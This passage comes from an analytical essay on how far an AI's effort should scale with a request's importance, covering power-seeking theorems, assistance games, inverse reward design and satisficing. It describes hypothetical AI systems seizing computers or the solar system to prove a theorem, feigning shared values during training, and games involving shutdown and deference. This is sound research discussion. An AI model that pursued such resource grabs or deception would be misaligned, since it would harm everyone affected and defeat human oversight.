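score = V × (chance of success) − cost

If V is $10 million, using the data centre is worth $9.0 million before costs, and using the world's computers is worth $9.9 million. The agent can therefore justify spending at most $900,000 more to get from 0.90 to 0.99. Taking over every computer on Earth would cost far more than that, so the agent stays in the data centre. If the person asking is just curious and would pay $100 for the answer, even the data centre is worth using only if it costs less than $90. If V is $10 billion, the agent may spend up to $900 million more for the same increase from 0.90 to 0.99.

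The two agents can know the same things. The first may know V to the nearest cent, but this affects its choice between the two plans only if V is in the score. It might still use this knowledge, for example to persuade a rich sponsor to lend it more computers. While people can still switch it off, it may stay in the data centre and behave just like the second agent, because trying to seize more would probably leave it with no proof.

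The cost term matters as much as V. Suppose the second agent's score counts only its own electricity bill, and breaking into everybody else's computers adds $50,000 to that bill. The break-in then gains $900,000 for $50,000, so the score favors it. To keep its effort in proportion, the agent needs a score that includes the harm it does to others as well as the value of the solution.

### Why indifference is dangerous

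A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems is not hostile to anyone, so perhaps it would leave people alone. The physicist Frank Tipler has asserted that powerful agents would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares designed their model partly to examine such claims.

They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. The agent holds a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter and technology. At each step it allots resources to the regions and chooses an action in each one, limited by the resources allotted there. Its actions change the states of the regions and may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent halts, its utility function assigns a number to the final state of each region and adds the numbers together. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

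If the agent is indifferent to a region, its only possible reason to act there is to get resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for getting them a "cheap lunch" if it eventually yields at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels do with the energy that went into making them. They first prove that if a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region. This result is fairly weak, because the agent may do equally well by leaving the region alone.

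Their next theorem explains why. Let u be the best total the agent can achieve outside the region without any resources from it. If a cheap lunch in the region would provide enough resources for a strategy elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is because taking them allows a total above u elsewhere, leaving them alone allows u at most, and the region itself contributes the same amount either way.

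They then let the agent care a little about the region. Let Δu be the most that the state of the region can change the agent's score. If the region's resources would make possible a strategy that scores more than u + Δu elsewhere, the agent still takes them. Their model has no probabilities, but the result applies loosely to the agent that gains 0.09 from the world's computers. A concern for the owners that can change its score by at most 0.05 does not protect them, because the agent gains more than that by taking their property.

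Even a lot of care may not help if it is the wrong kind. In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of places marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. In a region with zero weight, the agent burns every bit or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on. In a region with positive weight, it burns bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains. If people live in a region and prefer a particular mixture of 0s and 1s, they lose out whether the region's weight is zero or positive.

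Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought the Earth would likely be worth stripping for resources. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. The asteroid belt may have far more resources, but an agent that profits from both will take both. It will trade with people only while trading brings in more than taking things by force.

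Much depends on the assumption that the agent maximises a fixed utility function exactly, which makes it more or less omniscient. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on and lets regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that no realistic system could maximise exactly. They expected a sufficiently powerful approximation to strip the same regions of resources if it could figure out how, but conceded that the model does not show when a limited system would start to behave this way. The model also has no separate penalty for effort. Resources matter only for what they can still achieve, so any reluctance to use them has to come from the utility function.

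The theorem also has an exception for some goals. If the data centre were certain to produce the proof, an agent that scores 1 for a proof could do no better, so it would have no reason to take anything else. In practice, an agent is rarely certain, and it could always use more computers to check the proof again.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) argues that the rules about regions and resources are too specific to give much support to a claim about agents in general. He instead used a decision tree, in which an agent passes through choices and chance events to an outcome. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he imagined drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He concluded that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But in many situations nobody can tell which of two options gives more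 power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result can't be used to predict its choice. The result is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The machine that can rebuild the solar system is such an agent, so Tarsney's criticism weakens the story less than it would weaken many more modest predictions.

### Systems that do not maximise anything

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned whether a system that pursues goals has to be a utility maximiser, which takes every effective opportunity to raise its score. No physical system can fully do this because the calculation is intractable, so any real system that pursues goals is what she called a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome in many circumstances but not all.

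Grace imagined a range of increasingly ambitious thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on, and a better one also controls the windows. Far along the range, a system keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace saw no strong reason to expect the economy to favour systems at the ambitious end. A house-tidying robot could consist of a huge number of rules, such as raising its hands to its waist when it is in the kitchen, and tidy reliably without searching for strange new ways to do it. An AI that works to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good executive but never think of manipulating everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way.

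Some theorists expect such systems to make themselves more consistent over time, since inconsistent preferences lead to waste. Grace agreed that there is some pressure toward consistency but doubted that it always makes a system more consistent. Her example is an entity that prefers apples to bananas, treats bananas and oranges alike, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

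This is a good objection to treating the Riemann machine as the default. A pseudo-agent might work on the theorem in the data centre, fail, and say so. But being a pseudo-agent does not give a system a sense of importance either. The house-tidying robot won't seize the neighbour's house, but it also won't stop tidying when it finds someone unconscious on the floor unless one of its rules happens to cover that. Buyers may also want more than a pseudo-agent. Grace allowed that people want goal-directed systems because they can give the system an objective and have it achieved, and Tarsney expects developers to choose increasingly agentic systems for their economic value.

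In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objected to a different step. He distinguished three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might be equally reluctant to seize power.

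He pointed out that a slight error in an AI's values would not remove this reluctance. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, because it had a goal people did not want it to have, but nobody would need to fear it. The catastrophe requires something like "catastrophic underweighting", where the AI assigns far too little disvalue to people's disempowerment, or "rapid swamping", where it could come to value some other goal so much that this outweighs the disvalue. These are close to the conditions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an agent that cares a little. The theorem shows what follows if Δu is small compared with the gain, but Thorstad is right that someone still has to argue that it would be small, and no theorem about maximisers can settle that.

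### Whether a trivial goal would last

Other critics think intelligence and goals affect each other too much for a brilliant machine to keep a trivial purpose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios like the paperclip story highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. In living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept most of this, since he expected any evolved creature, even an alien, to have motives connected with food, injury or offspring. But he argued that an artificial mind need not have such a history. Even if training ties a machine's intelligence to its values, we still need to know which values those are.

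*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, grants that an AI can know what you meant and not care. It disputes that a machine that reflects on and improves itself would keep a "semantically thin" goal such as maximising paperclips. As its understanding of physics changed, the machine would have to keep translating the everyday idea of bent wire into new terms. It would also have to ignore the discovery that the goal was an accident of training, and hold off competitors that pursue intelligence and power directly. The essay predicts that the machines that win this competition would come to value intelligence for its own sake.

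The translation problem is real for paperclips but much smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, which means the same thing whatever physics turns out to be. Competition also has less effect once a single machine has no rivals left. The essay treats this second point as the strongest objection to its view, and argues that a machine would need a great deal of intelligence just to stay in that position. That may be true, but the machine could use intelligence for that purpose without valuing it for its own sake. Even if the essay's prediction came true, people would gain little. A machine devoted to becoming more intelligent has as much use for the solar system as one devoted to a proof, and the essay itself does not predict peaceful coexistence.

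*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a narrower objection. It accepts that no fact about the world can force a final goal on an agent, but finds this argument weak when applied to how the agent pursues that goal. This matters here because all of the Riemann machine's harm comes from how it pursues its goal. The distinction makes no difference to a pure maximiser, which chooses its methods by the same score as everything else. But a system that learned its methods from human examples might also pick up people's scruples about them.

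### Goals that nobody wrote down

Bensinger's picture of programmers writing a goal into a seed does not fit today's language models. They learn to predict enormous amounts of text and are then trained further to respond to people. Nobody writes them a utility function, and they could discuss how much a sick child matters to its parents long before they could do much damage. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, seemed to have common sense and mostly did what people intended. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) started a long dispute over whether this counts against the older argument.

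People on MIRI's side usually answered that nobody had ever doubted an AI could understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett accepted this and didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about anything. But he recalled that MIRI had also considered it hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would. Developers must be able to use such a function, and a system that merely understands human values doesn't give them one, because it might lie about those values or say nothing. GPT-4 gave reasonable ratings when people asked for them, so Barnett thought developers would soon be able to use a successor's answers as an adequate "human value function".

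As evidence of what MIRI had believed, Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about. Barnett read Bensinger's essay in the same way. The genie in the essay obeys, but it cares too much about the function its makers gave it and not at all about what they had in mind.

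Soares remembered the history differently, with people arguing that an AI could obviously work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good with language before it could match humans at science in general, and that this changed some of their models. A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his wording, which had led many readers to think he was claiming that MIRI expected AIs not to understand people. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what the user meant and do not follow the literal instructions to an extreme.

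Barnett seems right that language models weaken Bensinger's case. In the invented example, programmers can ask a language model to estimate V and the harm to other people, and put its answers into the score. They still have to make a powerful system choose by that score, which is the part Bensinger and Soares call caring.

Such answers are also risky to use as a target. A function that misjudges one outcome in a million is an excellent guide to everyday decisions, but a powerful system that searches for the highest-rated outcome may find the one that the function overrates. Barnett anticipated a demand for better-than-human judgement and called it unreasonable and inconsistent with the standard in MIRI's earlier essays. He may be right about the essays, but the search could still find the function's errors.

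Grace had been optimistic about learned values for a similar reason. Yudkowsky had warned that leaving one component out of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compared this to leaving the nose off a face. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, but programs that learn from photographs almost never do, so a system that learned human values from examples might come very close to them. The comparison is encouraging about what systems can represent, but Grace made an exception for what they want, because training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share people's values until it is free to pursue its own.

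Thorstad ran a small test on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that he described as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering, not to cause needless harm. Thorstad took this as evidence that a superintelligence would not need its goals in the form of crude, hard-coded instructions. The answer is good evidence that the model knows what matters but weak evidence of what a system would do, because the agent that scores 1 for a proof could have given the same answer. To tell such an agent from one that means what it says, somebody has to watch how it behaves when it has to give something up to make the proportionate choice.

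Greater capability has not so far closed every gap between knowing what matters and acting on it. According to *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), language models are far more capable than those of three years earlier, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), unfaithful accounts of their own reasoning and unsafe use of tools have persisted across generations. This gives reason to doubt that such faults will disappear on their own as systems get smarter, but it does not show whether they are becoming rarer.

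If nobody writes a language model's goals, they have to come from training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Several quite different motivations fit this description. A system that gives the worried parent an urgent answer and the hobbyist a relaxed one may have come to value what each of them needs. It may instead value high ratings, or have some unrelated long-term goal best served by getting through training unchanged. As long as proportionate answers get good ratings, all three systems give the same answers.

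## The view that a system can learn people's priorities and ask when unsure

In the Riemann story, somebody gives a machine a fixed goal and the machine treats it as everything people want. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose textbook helped to spread the story, has proposed a machine that aims to give people what they want but starts out unsure what that is, and treats their words and conduct as evidence. A request to prove the Riemann hypothesis would then be one piece of evidence among many. Yudkowsky had wanted builders to give a system the purpose of a task along with the task, whereas Russell's machine would have to find out the purpose for itself, including how much the answer matters.

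### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, puts this proposal into mathematical form. It builds on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and works out which goals would make that behaviour the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method to give machines the right goals. First, a robot that watched people in the morning could learn the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be for them to have coffee. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is. The robot would also learn more if it could ask what a button does.

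Their alternative is a game, which researchers now often call an assistance game, between a human and a robot. Before it starts, chance picks a value for θ, which stands for everything about the human's preferences that affects the reward. The human sees θ. The robot has only a prior, meaning a probability for each value that θ might have. At every step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward:

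reward = R(state of the world, human's action, robot's action; θ)

The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Because the robot and the human share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, even though no rule requires it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the pair can still achieve the highest expected total reward if the robot's behaviour depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

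In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected people to work this way would learn from the two paperclips only that θ was above 0.5. If it had started out considering all values of θ equally likely, it would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.80. The human can instead make one of each, giving up 0.04. If the robot takes this as a sign that θ is close to 0.5, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Someone who adds "no rush, just curious" to a question similarly makes a little extra effort to get a more suitable answer.

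In the Riemann case, θ would include V, the value of the proof to the person asking, and how they feel about the electricity bill and the solar system. The robot considers how likely a person with each possible θ would be to phrase the request this way. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask for the proof need it badly and the rest are curious. If both groups were equally likely to send the request with no explanation, the robot's estimate of the chance that this person needs the proof badly would stay at 1 per cent. But people whose careers depend on a result tend to mention it. If only 20 per cent of them would send the request with no explanation, compared with 90 per cent of the curious, the estimate drops to about 0.2 per cent.

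The same reasoning fails with the mushroom, because a parent in a hurry leaves out the explanation. If 95 per cent of parents and 90 per cent of hobbyists would send just the photograph and the four words, the missing explanation should slightly raise the estimate of an emergency. A system that had learned its habits from mathematicians would instead cut the estimate to about a fifth.

The robot has much better evidence about how much people value the solar system than about V, the value of the proof. People look before they cross the road, see doctors and feed their children, which makes it nearly certain that the person asking would rather live than have the proof. An assistance-game robot should therefore avoid the catastrophe easily. It should find it harder to tell a proof worth $100 from one worth $10 million.

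Such games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with no more than about ten possible goals, and unrealistic ones such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which the human's private information can change between rounds, as the importance of a request does. It gives efficient methods for both players to learn strategies that perform within a fixed factor of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

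The proposal also assumes that builders can make a machine whose only objective is the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the problem to that of an employer and an employee. Employees have desires of their own, but they thought misalignment in AI arises entirely because people cannot state the right reward function. If people could state it, they could program it in. That assumption is fair for a robot with a written reward function, but for a system that gets its goals from training, it leaves out what Bensinger and Soares consider the hard part, getting the system to care.

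### A stated goal as evidence

Even a carefully written goal may be only a clue to what the person wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that designers choose a reward function with certain situations in mind, and that it gives a robot little information about any others. They compared this to the way people understand language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

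Their method starts from the idea that designers are fairly good at their job. The probability that a designer would state a particular goal, given what they truly want, is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the situations the designer had in mind)

The number β measures how well the designer chooses. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to work backwards from the stated goal to a probability for each possible true goal. If two candidate goals would lead to the same behaviour in the designer's situations, the stated goal is equally strong evidence for both, even if the designer wrote down one of them.

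"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She plans for a map that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and doesn't think to mention lava. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5 per cent lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through it. A second robot recognises that the reward function is no guide to lava, because Alice would have got the same behaviour on her own map whatever she thought of lava. It samples goals she might have had and picks the route with the best worst-case result across them, which goes around the lava.

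This worked reliably in simple versions where the robot could detect each type of terrain. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some of the lava as target. A system that sorts every message into a familiar category, such as "nature question", could miss signs of an emergency in the same way.

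In the Riemann story, the conversion of the solar system corresponds to the lava, because the person who asked for the proof didn't have it in mind. That person was picturing a computer on a desk or perhaps in a data centre, where "find a proof" and "find a proof without killing anyone" lead to the same behaviour. The wording is therefore no evidence that the person would accept the deaths. A cautious robot would leave the planets alone even if it didn't know what the proof was worth.

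But this caution also leads to neglect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. If a critical problem needed a step that nobody had thought of, the robot would avoid that step as it avoids lava. Averaging over the possible goals would remove this bias, but it would also discard the information about how uncertain the robot is, since the plan that is best on average is the best plan for the average goal. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

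### How long to keep working

A system that has estimated what an answer is worth still has to decide how long to work on it. Much earlier, Russell and Eric Wefald had defined the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the system's decision, minus the harm done by the delay. The system should keep computing while this value is positive, and then act. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of their book, lists two cases in which more computation is not worthwhile: the delay may do more harm than the computation does good, or the computation may not change what the system does. Identifying the parent's mushroom is at first an example of the second case, because the advice is to call a poison centre for every species that might be dangerous.

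An invented example shows how effort depends on importance. Suppose that after c units of work the chance of having solved a problem is 1 − e^(−c), so each unit removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance of failure. A unit costs $10 and a solution is worth V. Then

net value = V × (1 − e^(−c)) − 10c

A little more work is worthwhile as long as V × e^(−c), the gain per extra unit, is above $10. The two are equal at

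best effort = ln(V/10)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If V is $10 or less, the best effort is zero. For V = $100 it is 2.3 units, and for V = $1,000,000 it is 11.5. The second problem is ten thousand times as important but deserves only five times as much work, because the early units do most of the good. With 2.3 units the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and with 11.5 it fails once in 100,000 attempts.

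The expected net value of each amount of effort is as follows:

| | 2.3 units of work | 11.5 units of work |
|---|---|---|
| Solution worth $100 | $67 | −$15 |
| Solution worth $1,000,000 | $899,977 | $999,875 |

The system loses about $99,900 if it treats the critical problem as an idle question, and about $82 if it treats the idle question as critical. If it can't ask, it should therefore do the larger amount of work whenever the chance that the problem is critical exceeds roughly 1 in 1,200.

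This is a strong argument for erring on the side of effort only if the $10 covers everything a unit of work does to the world, including harm to other people. In the Riemann story, over-commitment kills everyone, which the $82 loss leaves out. The argument also depends on the shape of the curve. If success came only after, say, a thousand units of work, doing a little work on either problem would be pointless, and the $100 problem would deserve none.

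### What a question is worth

With the mushroom, the system doesn't know V. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an emergency in which good help is worth $1,000,000, and that otherwise the answer is worth $100 to a curious hobbyist. The average value is

0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,099

so a system that has to answer without knowing more should do ln(1,009.9), or about 6.9, units of work. That is three times what the hobbyist's question deserves and well short of what the parent's does. Its expected net value is about $10,020.

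If the system could learn the truth first, it would do 2.3 units for a hobbyist and 11.5 for a parent. The expected net value would be about $10,065, so learning the truth is worth about $45. About $36 of this comes from not wasting work on hobbyists and only $9 from serving parents better, because 6.9 units already remove most of the risk in an emergency. A system that ignored the 1 per cent and did 2.3 units for everyone would gain far more from asking.

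So the system should ask when a question costs less than $45, including the trouble to the person who answers. This assumes the answer is true, but people sometimes say something is urgent when it isn't.

It also assumes that nothing gets worse while the system waits, which is wrong for a child who has eaten a poisonous mushroom. Suppose help in an emergency is worth $1 million and loses 1 per cent of that value, or $10,000, with each minute of delay. If the chance of an emergency is 1 per cent, a minute's wait costs $100 on average, so a question worth about $45 isn't worth asking if the reply takes longer than about 27 seconds. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes an early attempt to handle this kind of trade-off in a high-stakes medical domain. The system estimated the expected value of computation to decide how much effort to put into a problem before acting or moving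 to another.

The system can often give urgent advice and ask a question in the same message. It can write that anyone who has eaten the mushroom should call a poison centre now and keep what is left, then ask whether anyone has. The parent loses no time, and the hobbyist has to read only one extra sentence. That sentence is worth including when the chance of an emergency is 1 per cent, but not when the photograph shows an oak tree.

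### Asking people who are busy

Asking questions becomes a bigger burden when many systems put them to the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that work for one human. In its running example, a manager's agents each handle a purchase, and each lacks one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that does not depend on it. It can also submit a question to the manager, who is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty.

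Suppose an agent has asked its question, the manager is busy, and the agent has no other work left. Wang and colleagues showed that it should search again only if

q × (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds and c is its cost. A successful search saves η, the cost of the manager's answer. It also saves the wait for that answer, which costs w per period and lasts 1/a periods on average if the manager is free with probability a in each period. This is the same comparison as in the value of computation. Each failed search makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records, so q falls and the agent eventually stops searching. In one example it stops after five failures. When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. In the same example it should ask immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches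 if it costs 8.

They also found that an agent with other useful work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one case, the manager had a 50 per cent chance of having to answer, and adding a single unit of work raised that to 75 per cent. An assistant that asks a lot of questions therefore isn't necessarily wasting people's time.

The manager should sometimes leave the most urgent task until later. Suppose a delay to task A does four times as much harm as an equal delay to task B, and A's agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer in the records, compared with 10 per cent for B's. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a less urgent task C, whose answer is in no record, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches, because if that search succeeds, the manager can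 answer C next. Wang and colleagues proved that no score calculated from each task separately can always give the right order.

The paper's own policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then carried out purchasing tasks under several policies and chose the correct supplier all 640 times. When the human was rarely free and searches were expensive, the new policy saved 11.2 per cent on average compared with one that ignored the queue. This test used only ten sets of tasks, the savings varied a great deal between them, and the human was a script that always gave the right answer.

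The study's main limitation in the mushroom case is that the controller knows from the start how much a delay to each task matters, which is the fact missing from the parent's message. The agents in the model also never act on a guess, so the study does not cover a system that gives urgent advice and asks a question at the same time. Its results apply best to an office where someone has already sorted the tasks by importance.

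A shortage can also arise when many people share one robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell also co-wrote, studies a robot that acts for several humans who may want very different things. In its main example, the humans show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Results from voting theory suggest that people will have reason to mislead a robot like this. Someone who wants more of its effort could act as if their problem mattered more than it does. The paper examines how far this temptation shrinks when people must give something up to make a misleading choice. A system that treats conduct as evidence might therefore put more trust in signals of importance that require a sacrifice, although this would favour people who can more easily make one.

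### What two companies tell their models

Today's language models do not generally solve an assistance game before each answer, but some of their developers' written guidance has a similar aim. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. Claude should look for a person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and the final goals behind them. Somebody who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

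Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it also says that overcautious assistants ask more questions than necessary on simple tasks, and it considers unhelpfulness a drawback even when caution justifies it. The document has no formula for deciding when to ask. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting rules, which it thinks often fail to anticipate new situations.

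It makes an exception of sorts for danger to life. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude talks about, but when human life is at risk, Claude should by default still refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information. If the business behind a mushroom identification app told Claude to discuss only species, Claude should still tell the parent to get help. This default covers how Claude should act once it has recognised the danger, but not how it should recognise a danger that the message does not mention.

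OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) warned that an assistant may misunderstand a task and pursue the wrong objective, for example by deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI said the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

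This advice is close to weighing the value of a question. Moving the files into a folder is easy to undo if the assistant has guessed wrong, so asking first would gain little. Deleting them is acceptable under only one reading of the request and may be permanent, so the assistant should wait for an answer. Anthropic's guidance focuses more on the person's deeper reasons, and OpenAI's warning focuses more on the action that could go wrong, but an assistant needs to consider both to judge how much effort a request needs. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

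### A system that is sure of the wrong thing

A common objection to Russell's proposal is that the machine asks and defers only while it is uncertain. As it learns about people, it grows more certain of what they want and gains less from asking. This does no harm if its model of people is right, and a good assistant should ask less over time. But a system with a wrong model can become just as confident and also stop asking.

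Suppose, in the mushroom example, that a system has wrongly concluded that only one such message in a million comes from an emergency, when the true figure is still 1 per cent. It calculates that learning the truth is worth about 10 cents, so it will hardly ever ask. It does 2.3 units of work for everyone and loses, on average, about $940 more per message than a system that also doesn't ask but has the right estimate. The loss comes from the wrong estimate, since the system applies the rule for choosing effort correctly.

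More evidence would eventually correct that estimate, provided the system found out which messages came from parents. But evidence cannot lead the system to a possibility it never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that inverse reward design cannot be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward function or a reasonable approximation of it. Their model of designers' mistakes was also simple and left out systematic bias. People who consistently understate how much they need help would mislead such a system, however many of them it observed.

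Russell's side replies partly that the system should stay broadly uncertain about what people want. Its builders should give it a rich set of possible goals and better models of human error, and have it ask people follow-up questions. The system should also treat protests as evidence. In an assistance game, reaching for the off switch is evidence about a person's goals, like any other action, so a robot built to pursue those goals has reason to reconsider.

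A system that considers the wrong set of possibilities may not notice its mistake even when someone protests. For example, it might consider only different kinds of hobbyist. A frantic second message from the parent is unlikely under all of them, but their probabilities still have to add up to one, so the system may conclude that it is talking to an unusually excitable hobbyist. To notice its mistake, it has to check how badly all its explanations predicted the message, as well as which predicted it best. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions a robot that responds in roughly this way. After seeing certain human actions, it would typically "lose situational confidence" and choose not to act.

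This reply suits the case of the Riemann machine, because a robot that stops when people behave in ways it can't explain will leave the solar system alone. The reply works only if the robot's check is sound and people can see what it is doing in time to object. In the parent's case, a system that does nothing when it loses confidence makes the error it needed to avoid. It needs another fallback, such as giving the emergency advice anyway or passing the message to a human.

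## The view that effort should be limited without relying on the system's judgement

A system can be confident and still have the wrong priorities, so some researchers want a limit that prevents extreme effort on any single request, whatever the system believes about the problem. Under such a limit, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not consume the solar system's resources, even if it had badly overestimated how much the proof mattered.

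Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, contrasted this approach with the more usual one of adding conditions to a goal. A builder might tell the machine to find a proof without killing anyone. As the machine grows more powerful, the builder has to keep adding conditions, such as not to imprison anyone and not to make people feel less free.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how little error such an approach can tolerate. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people and the agent each rate every state from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two sets of ratings differ in at most a certain fraction of states, and the agent then gets steadily better at reaching the states it rates highest. If people rate no state as 1, a single wrong rating can produce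 the worst outcome.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which allow four settings. The agent rates three of them exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. It rates the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 1.0, so it chooses that one. The example shows only that training could leave such an error, not that it is likely to. But if the agent had picked at random from the settings it rated at 0.7 or more, it would have avoided the crash two times out of three.

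Maier, Maier and David (2025) argued in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that builders cannot find out in advance how hard a system can pursue an imperfect goal before the results turn bad. They concluded that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer stops searching when it finds an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that aims to meet an aspiration level instead of achieving the best possible result. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes Simon's ideas as a foundation for AI agents that work with limited resources.

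Suppose a satisficer, a machine that accepts any plan that is good enough, needs a plan with at least a 0.95 probability of producing a proof. Using a large data centre for a month gives 0.96 and using all the world's computers gives 0.99, so both plans pass. The satisficer has no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on which it considers first or on a tie-breaking rule. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an essay about such agents, pointed out that people usually want to be satisfied quickly. Speed would be a bad tie-breaker here because using all the world's computers would be faster. Choosing the plan with the smallest burden would work, but only if that included the harm to everyone else.

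If the data centre gives only 0.90, the 0.95 threshold makes things worse, because only the extreme plan passes. If no plan passes, the machine may never stop searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simple model of choice, where exploration does not settle when the threshold is too high. The paper also examines adjusting the threshold based on observations. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) says thresholds may have to change, partly because some will prove poorly calibrated. But a system that adjusts its own threshold is again judging how much effort the problem deserves.

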